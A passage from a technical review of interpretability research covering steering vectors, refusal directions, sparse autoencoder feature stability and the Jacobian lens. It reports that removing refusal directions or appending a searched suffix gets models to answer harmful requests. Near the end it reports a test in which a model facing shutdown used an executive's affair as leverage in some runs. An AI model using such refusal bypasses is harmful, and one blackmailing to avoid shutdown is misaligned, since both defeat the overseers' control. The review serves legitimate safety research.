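In a separate test, the added vector was as long as v, and it moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering with v had. By the paper's definition, which requires identical outputs, these vectors aren't equivalent.

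Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this test as support, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more. But the replacement also removes v's own effect. In a model that responded equally strongly to every direction, the added vector would change the logits about 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as the replacement. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. In Llama, where v moved the logits more than a random vector did, they were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68.

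It is also hard to tell how much steering changed the scores, because the paper plots them against steering strength but reports no effect size for steering compared with not steering. If neither vector had any effect, the d between them would also be close to zero.

This matters for the paper's most striking result, which compares v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet d was only 0.19. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and v raises the sentiment score by E. The principal component is then −0.54v + 0.84u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. In the linear approximation, it can match v's effect only if u raises the score by about 1.8E. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same procedure could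 have returned the opposite vector. The simpler explanation is that neither vector moved the scores much.

Some of the other differences weren't negligible. The average d across 50 random directions was as high as 0.29 for one trait and model, and d reached about 0.7 in a test that varied the type of prompt. These experiments are weak evidence that very different vectors steer equally well.

### The effect downstream

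The null-space argument still gives a reason to compare vectors by vJ, their effect on the outputs, instead of by their entries. Vectors that differ by a null direction have the same vJ. Rewriting the network doesn't change vJ either, because v becomes vM, J becomes M⁻¹J, and M and M⁻¹ cancel. J-lens vectors use the same idea, averaging effects of this kind over many contexts.

J differs between prompts, so a steering vector has a different effect in each context. A more serious drawback is that vJ can't distinguish between internal states with the same effect on the next token, and an internal target may have to distinguish them.

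Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide better evidence that different vectors can share an effect, because they studied refusal, where steering clearly works. They got three models to comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests by subtracting the same kind of difference-of-averages vector that Arditi and colleagues used, and to refuse at least 97% of harmless requests by adding it. They also trained refusal vectors by two other methods in two of the models, and the cosines between vectors from different methods were only 0.10 to 0.42.

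For each vector, they estimated how much of its effect passed through each connection between the model's components. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The steering vectors mainly changed what attention heads copy rather than which tokens they attend to. Freezing the attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced steering success by 9% on average, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%. Some overlap in the steering vectors' pathways is unsurprising, since they were all added at the same layer for the same purpose. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 are nearly orthogonal, so the shared pathway describes what they do better than a shared direction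 would.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal, and this direction became the standard example of one that controls behaviour. To remove a direction r of length 1, one replaces each activation h with h − (h·r)r.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that would do the same. They adjusted r by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

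r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular to each other and none of the λ's is negative. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions. In the larger cones, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Still, two perpendicular directions can both control refusal, so no single direction is *the* refusal direction.

Perpendicular directions may also interact. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-averages one, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals,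 and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the usual direction did.

This is good evidence that refusal can fail in several ways. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses several mechanisms, because a gradient search can find directions that work even if ordinary inputs never activate them. The search also used target answers produced by steering with the usual direction, so every new direction was optimized to reproduce that direction's effect. To test whether inputs could affect one of the new directions, the researchers searched for text that, when appended to harmful requests, would both weaken that direction and get the model to answer. The text they found weakened the direction and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. This shows that inputs can affect the direction, but the search targeted it, so the result doesn't show that they usually do.

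In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused request, including hate speech, requests with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The researchers describe this as a single control knob that also changes the style of the refusal. For example, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it emphasise that it isn't human.

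However, most of these figures come from steering so strong that the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects can hardly differ. Removing the directions gave much more varied results. In Qwen-7B, removing a single category's direction stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the category. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87%. In Gemma, no single category's direction stopped more than 14%, but the mixed direction stopped 81%. So removing a direction may do little to prevent refusal, even if adding it induces refusal.

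### Where and in which coordinates?

The refusal direction also depends on the token position where it is measured. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A successful jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor might therefore flag the request at the instruction but miss it at the later tokens.

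The layer also matters. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a cosine of about −0.01 between the refusal directions for English and Bashkir at layer 30, the usual layer for extracting the English direction. But the Bashkir signal peaked around layers 35 to 40. The near-zero cosine therefore shows that the two signals aren't aligned at layer 30, not that the model lacks a refusal signal in Bashkir.

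Some claims about refusal directions also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Refusal Steering* (2025) sorted the entries of one steering vector by size, found that they declined gradually, and concluded that refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction". But a vector has a single direction however many nonzero entries it has, and a rotation can always reduce those entries to one, as when (3, 4) becomes (5, 0).

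Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a refusal vector in Llama 3.2 3B lost only about 5% of its success on one set of harmful requests when they set all but 9 of its 3,072 entries to zero. That could be convenient for an engineer working with that copy of the model. But like Sweeney's lists of refusal coordinates, the nine entries are specific to one set of weights. A general rotation would spread the same vector over thousands of coordinates.

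### Does perpendicular mean unrelated?

Researchers often take a cosine near zero as evidence that a model treats two concepts separately, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.12 and −0.06, in two models, between the refusal direction and a direction for the assistant persona. It concludes that the two operate in "largely independent subspaces". These cosines don't change when the residual stream rotates, so they aren't basis artifacts, but the conclusion still needs an intervention to support it.

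Park, Choe and Veitch tried to give perpendicularity a clearer meaning in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. They then look for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, under which the directions of such concepts are always perpendicular. Their example of this *causal inner product* is

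⟨a, b⟩ = aC⁻¹bᵀ,

where a and b are concept directions, such as the readout direction for "queen" minus the one for "king", and C is the covariance matrix of the readout directions of all tokens. This amounts to whitening the readout directions before taking ordinary dot products.

Under their assumptions, the causal inner product also converts a concept's readout direction into the direction to add to an activation to change that concept. It therefore supplies the extra geometry needed to turn a probe into a steering vector. The inner product doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either, because if a change of basis turns every readout direction a into aN, then C becomes NᵀCN, and N cancels from the formula.

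Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. They repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper on categories of concepts, applying the same whitening to other words. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. So did categories they had filled with random objects. Even a random, untrained readout matrix gave the same pattern.

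To see why, suppose a model had no more tokens than its stream has dimensions, and the readout directions were otherwise unrestricted. Whitening would then put all tokens at equal distances from each other, and the difference between any two tokens would be exactly perpendicular to the difference between any other two, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are much larger, so whitening can't make all these differences exactly perpendicular. But random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, so we should expect a value that close to zero by default.

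The objection shows that near-perpendicular concepts are poor evidence for the causal inner product, but not that the causal inner product is wrong. A better test would compare how accurately the causal and ordinary inner products predict the side effects of steering. Even if the causal inner product did better, it would have limited use for alignment, because it applies only to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Golechha and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness with such a pair.

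### What the published claims can support

Most of these claims remain useful in a narrower form, which names the operation and the reading point.

| Published claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A probe finds the truth direction | A linear probe can reach a certain accuracy at this layer on this data. Other directions may do as well. |
| A single direction mediates refusal (Arditi and colleagues) | At a suitable layer and token position, removing one direction suppresses many refusals, and adding it induces them. It isn't the only such direction. |
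| Refusal lies in cones of up to five dimensions (Wollschläger and colleagues) | A search can find up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations mostly control refusal. The model may not normally use them all. |
| Distinct refusal directions act as one control knob (Joad and colleagues) | Adding any of them strongly enough makes the model refuse. Removing them has very different effects. |
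| Refusal vectors share a few important dimensions (Cheng and colleagues) | The vectors act through largely the same connections. The list of dimensions applies to one set of weights. |
| Infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent (Venkatesh and Kurapath) | Vectors that differ only by a direction with no effect on the outputs are equivalent. Nobody has shown that there are many such directions. |
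| Separable concepts are perpendicular (Park, Choe and Veitch) | One can choose an inner product that makes them so. Near-perpendicularity after whitening isn't evidence that the model learned to separate them. |

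## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders properties of the model?

Tiwari and colleagues used one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break a truth probe into features. A second SAE, trained on the same activations from different random starting weights, would probably have produced a partly different set of features. Before we call any feature "the deception feature", we need to know whether it is a property of the model or only of the SAE's training run.

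### Rotating and stretching the activations

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths f from an activation h, and its decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ:

f = σ(hE + b)

ĥ = fD + c

The function σ sets most strengths to zero and allows no negative ones. Row i of D is the direction of feature i, and b and c are biases. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many activations. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths and drops the penalty.

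Suppose we rotate every activation h to hQ and replace E with QᵀE, D with DQ and c with cQ. The encoder now computes hQQᵀE = hE, so every strength is unchanged. The reconstruction becomes ĥQ, and the error becomes (h − ĥ)Q, which has the same length as h − ĥ. Every dictionary for the original activations therefore has an exact counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same loss. Training with Adam may still produce a different dictionary on the rotated activations, because Adam's steps depend on the axes, but changing the random seed can also produce a different dictionary without any rotation.

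If we instead stretch the activations to hM, we can again adjust the SAE so that every feature's strength stays the same. But as Yao and colleagues point out, the reconstruction error becomes (h − ĥ)M, which generally has a different length. Suppose one dictionary leaves an error of (1, 0) and another leaves (0, 2). The squared errors are 1 and 4, so training favours the first dictionary. Stretching the first coordinate fivefold changes the squared errors to 25 and 4, so training then favours the second.

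Most SAEs are trained on the residual stream or the output of an MLP block, where the exact symmetries include rotations but not uneven stretches. The symmetries of attention values do include uneven stretches, so SAEs trained on the values of two equivalent copies of a model could learn different features.

Researchers sometimes stretch activations on purpose. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations of two small models before training SAEs on them. The accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose by about 7%, while explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, fell by about 5%. Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so these changes must come from the sparsity step or the course of training.

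*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested the loss more directly by giving more weight to errors in directions along which activations vary little. Features then recurred more often between training runs, but explained variance fell substantially. The choice of geometry therefore affects which features an SAE learns, but features also differ between runs that use the same geometry.

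### How many features recur?

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

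Only about 30% of features were shared between two SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it.

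Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature, meaning one whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

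The figures of 30% and 75% measure nearly the same thing, since the average chance that a feature reappears in another run is also the share of features that two runs are expected to have in common. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Reading point | Output of an MLP block | Residual stream |
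| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What must match | Encoder and decoder vectors | Decoder vectors |
| Features shared by two runs | About 30% | About 75% |

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, which would account for part of the gap. Requiring features to match one-to-one probably explains little of it, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched almost the same features with that requirement added. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well may matter more, but neither study isolates its effect.

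A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is far closer than two random directions would typically be in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, because two features can each match a third and be almost perpendicular to each other.

### What the unstable features do

To test whether the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features' strengths to zero and measured the effect on the reconstruction. They also inserted the altered reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still had only a small effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more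 damage.

The unstable features also tend to track the spelling of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of a language model's descriptions of unstable features and 11% of its descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

This is some reassurance that different SAEs share most of what matters for predicting ordinary text, but it is less reassuring for alignment. A feature that is active only when a model deceives someone would rarely be active on ordinary text, so removing it would hardly change the average loss, even if the feature were important for alignment.

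### One plane, many dictionaries

Suppose the activations for some concept are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE describes them with three directions 120 degrees apart. If we rotate all three directions by 60 degrees, the new dictionary does exactly as well, because the circle looks the same after the rotation. But the cosine between each old direction and the nearest new one is only 0.5, so none of the features match. The two dictionaries do share the plane that contains the circle.

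*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent such a curve or surface with a small group of features that are all active together, or with many features that each cover one patch. The paper found that SAEs mix the two in practice. It argues that this explains why features differ between runs, and why steering with a single feature often fails, since steering this way can push the activation off the surface.

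Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data to test whether crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrestricted directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those features still occupied similar subspaces in different runs.

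In GPT-2, the unstable features also seem to lie in roughly the same region across SAEs. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another's almost as well as for its own, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about equally well in another. But this region is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the stream's 768, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The finding is therefore evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't identify a small subspace for any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that crowding may not explain every unstable feature.

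### Would more data settle it?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold. The SAEs must have the same objective, the average loss on the data must converge to its true value, training must find the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The last condition fails for the circle, no matter how much data there is.

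They also compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 to 50 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, only 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Even these figures may be too high, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that they give as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise with so many features.

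In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Features that split and merge

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features improved it, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had.

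Some of the duplicates were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE, but others combined several features. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with only six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

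Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 features and represented each direction as a combination of about four of them. For example, it represented a feature for Albert Einstein with features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. These combinations captured only 55% of the variance in the directions.

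A deception feature could split in the same way. A small SAE might have one feature for deception in general, and a larger one might have separate features for lies told by fictional characters, scams, and attempts to mislead a user. A monitor that used the small SAE's feature would raise false alarms on novels. A monitor that used only one of the larger SAE's features might miss most kinds of deception.

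### Plausible features in random networks

Researchers often judge features by whether a language model can describe them. A model writes a description from texts on which the feature is active. The description scores well if a model can use it to predict where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the larger models, the scores were often similar to those for the trained models.

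A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, so an SAE can find features such as "the word *lion*". When Heap and colleagues replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every position, the scores fell nearly to chance. They also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and found that features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

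In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. SAEs whose directions were fixed at their random starting values explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE. Training the directions therefore matters, but several standard tests are poor at detecting how much.

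Repeatability does better than interpretability scores on the random-network test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that very few features recurred across seeds, although many still had high interpretability scores. This check is useful but covers only one small model.

### Making features repeatable

The share of unstable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty had almost none, while TopK SAEs had 5% to 12%. But at similar sparsity, the SAEs with the ordinary penalty explained less of the variance (0.83 versus 0.89).

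*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about TopK. It argues that TopK features are unique if the SAE reconstructs suitable data exactly and no two different sets of k active features produce the same activation. In a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97. On a language model's activations, matched features from different runs had an average cosine of 0.80. Many features could still fail to recur, because the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of features matched perfectly and 40% had a cosine of 0.5. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply to them.

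Another approach is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M, and the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384, so the number of recurring features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. The success rate of steering with single features also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

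Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This seems the most promising of these methods, although it requires training several SAEs.

### Does repeatable mean true of the model?

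Researchers can easily make features repeatable, without learning anything about the model, by starting every run from the same random weights. This has probably misled some of them already. Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, and that an earlier success in matching features between layers likely depended on this.

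Runs with different seeds share the same objective, so they may also share the same errors. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", then "blue square" may recur in every run. Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Repeatability is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one run, but finding out whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention.

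### What could "the deception feature" mean?

A developer can support the claim that adding or removing a single feature's direction changes how often the model deceives people in a given set of tests. Once an SAE has found the direction, anyone can test it like any other steering vector, without retraining the SAE. To call it *the* deception feature, the developer should also show that it recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes, and report how often it does. Even then, finding no active deception feature wouldn't show that the model wasn't deceiving anyone, because another SAE might have found a feature that this one missed.

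A group of features is a better unit than a single feature when a concept splits into several features or lies along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups by checking which features tend to activate together or exclude each other. This method recovered the true groups in synthetic data. An audit would also need a fixed rule for which features belong to the group, and evidence that the rule gives equivalent groups in different SAEs.

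A subspace doesn't depend on how an SAE divides it into features, so it can support a stronger claim if it is small and removing it changes deceptive behaviour. The region of unstable features in GPT-2 covers 450 of 768 dimensions, which is far too large to help an auditor much in locating deception.

The reconstruction is the most repeatable of all, but it doesn't single out any concept. It can also leave out the concept that matters. For example, an SAE lost most of the signal from Tiwari and colleagues' reward-hacking probe.

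## Which internal quantities stay fixed, and what do they say about the model?

A sparse autoencoder's results depend partly on choices made outside the model, such as the random seed and the size of the dictionary. Other measurements depend only on the model and have the same value in every equivalent copy, including products of weight matrices, readouts expressed in the model's vocabulary, and the effects of interventions on the output. But a fixed quantity may not matter for alignment. For example, researchers can measure exactly how much an attention head depends on word order without learning anything about whether the model is honest.

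### What query and key weights determine together

A head's query and key weights affect attention only through their product. With rotary position embedding, this product is W_QR(τ)W_Kᵀ, where R(τ) is the rotation for relative position τ. Bento measures how much it changes with distance:

ρ = the average over τ of ‖W_Q(R(τ) − I)W_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖².

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and τ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length. If a head has a single rotary plane and both weight matrices are the identity, the ratio is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the plane's rotation angle at distance τ. The ratio is close to 0 when the plane barely turns and reaches 4 at half a turn. A head with ρ = 0 gives each pair of stream vectors a score that is the same at every sampled distance.

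Changing the coordinates of the queries and keys doesn't affect ρ, because it leaves W_QR(τ)W_Kᵀ unchanged for every τ. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect ρ either, because it preserves the sums of squares, and a change of overall scale cancels in the ratio. But adding the same number to all of a query's scores can change ρ without changing the attention pattern, although Bento expects weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, to keep such additions small. Moving the RMSNorm gains into the weights also generally changes ρ, because it multiplies the rows of W_Q and W_K by unequal factors. Auditors who want to compare values of ρ should therefore move all the gains into the weights first.

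Bento ranked every head by ρ and by its induction score on repeated random sequences, then compared the two rankings. Induction is a well-studied behaviour in which a head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and A comes up again, an induction head helps the model predict B. A Spearman correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other.

| Model | Spearman correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
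|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% by ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The negative sign makes sense, since an induction head has to find the earlier A wherever it is. But ρ is a poor way to pick out individual heads, because the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 300 heads. Bento interprets ρ as a capacity, meaning that a head with a high ρ can use position but may ignore it on a given input.

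Bento also used ρ to decide which heads to change when adapting Mistral-7B to longer texts with a method called YaRN. Changing only the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity on 4,096-token texts from 5.4 to 130, while changing all the heads raised it to 163. Changing a random half might also have raised it less than changing all of them, so this is weak evidence that ρ selected the right heads.

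Other properties of the weights give similar information. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the subspaces of the residual stream that different heads read from and write to. These subspaces don't depend on the coordinates inside a head, and the angles between them don't change when the stream rotates. The method helped identify a head that attends to its own position and passes that information on, but overlap between subspaces doesn't by itself show what a head does. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a head's query-key weights use. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank tended to attend to more distant tokens. When the researchers limited these heads to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, the model could no longer retrieve a passkey from a long text. Limiting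 the high-rank heads made little difference.

An attention head's weight products describe how information can move through a model. To find one that bears on deception, a researcher would first have to use other methods to identify the heads involved in deception.

### Scores for words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer.

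A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in each coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ changes each coordinate of the final stream. With vectors written as columns, the definitions are

J = the average of ∂h_final(p′) / ∂h_ℓ(p)

v_t = Jᵀu_t.

The average runs over a thousand prompts, the positions p in each prompt, and every position p′ from p onwards. The vector u_t is the readout direction of token t, with the final gains folded in. Since v_t·h = u_t·(Jh), this dot product is the score t would get if J replaced all the later layers. The lens also normalizes Jh, as the model would, so the overall scale of the stream doesn't affect the scores. Sorting the tokens by score shows which ones the activation promotes, on average across contexts, either immediately or later in the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes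 these scores as a linear estimate of the model's expected future readouts.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) consider changing the basis at layer ℓ by any invertible matrix M and undoing the change in the layers after it. The activation h becomes Mh, J becomes JM⁻¹ and v_t becomes M⁻ᵀv_t. A J-lens vector therefore changes by the same rule as a probe, and the score v_t·h stays the same, but the angles between J-lens vectors can change. For example, if the vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activation is (2, 1), the scores are 2 and 3, and the cosine between the vectors is 0.71. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, the activation becomes (2, 10) and the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the cosine is now 0.995.

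The residual stream's own symmetries don't include stretches like this one, so they preserve the angles as well as the scores. The scores are still the safer choice because they would also stay the same under a stretch. A monitor should compare the scores of different words rather than set a threshold for one word's score, because only the differences affect the output probabilities, as with logits.

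Gurnee and colleagues also define a J-space, which consists of all weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It isn't a subspace, since adding two of its points can require more than 25 vectors. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space by ordinary distance, so this component rotates with the stream, but stretching the stream can change which point is nearest.

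### What the active words do

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, a swap like this changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

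The J-lens is built from effects on output words, so we would expect it to find directions that affect the model's output. A more informative test used probes for the intermediate concept that the researchers had made without the lens. They split each probe into its J-space component, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainders. The rate for the remainders fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

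One word vector can also serve several computations. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Swaps worked much less well in other categories. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, compared with none of 48 number swaps and 76 of all 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers.

Many tasks don't seem to need these words. Swapping the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" led the model to name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions.

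### Safety-relevant cases

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens associated with tests and simulations. After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180 runs, up from 0.

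Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour but not the only one, since the model still declined in most runs. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, which makes the result harder to interpret. The model reasons in text before it acts, so the missing words could have changed its decision even if its initial assessment of the scenario hadn't changed. Removing the same number of unrelated word directions would be a useful control.

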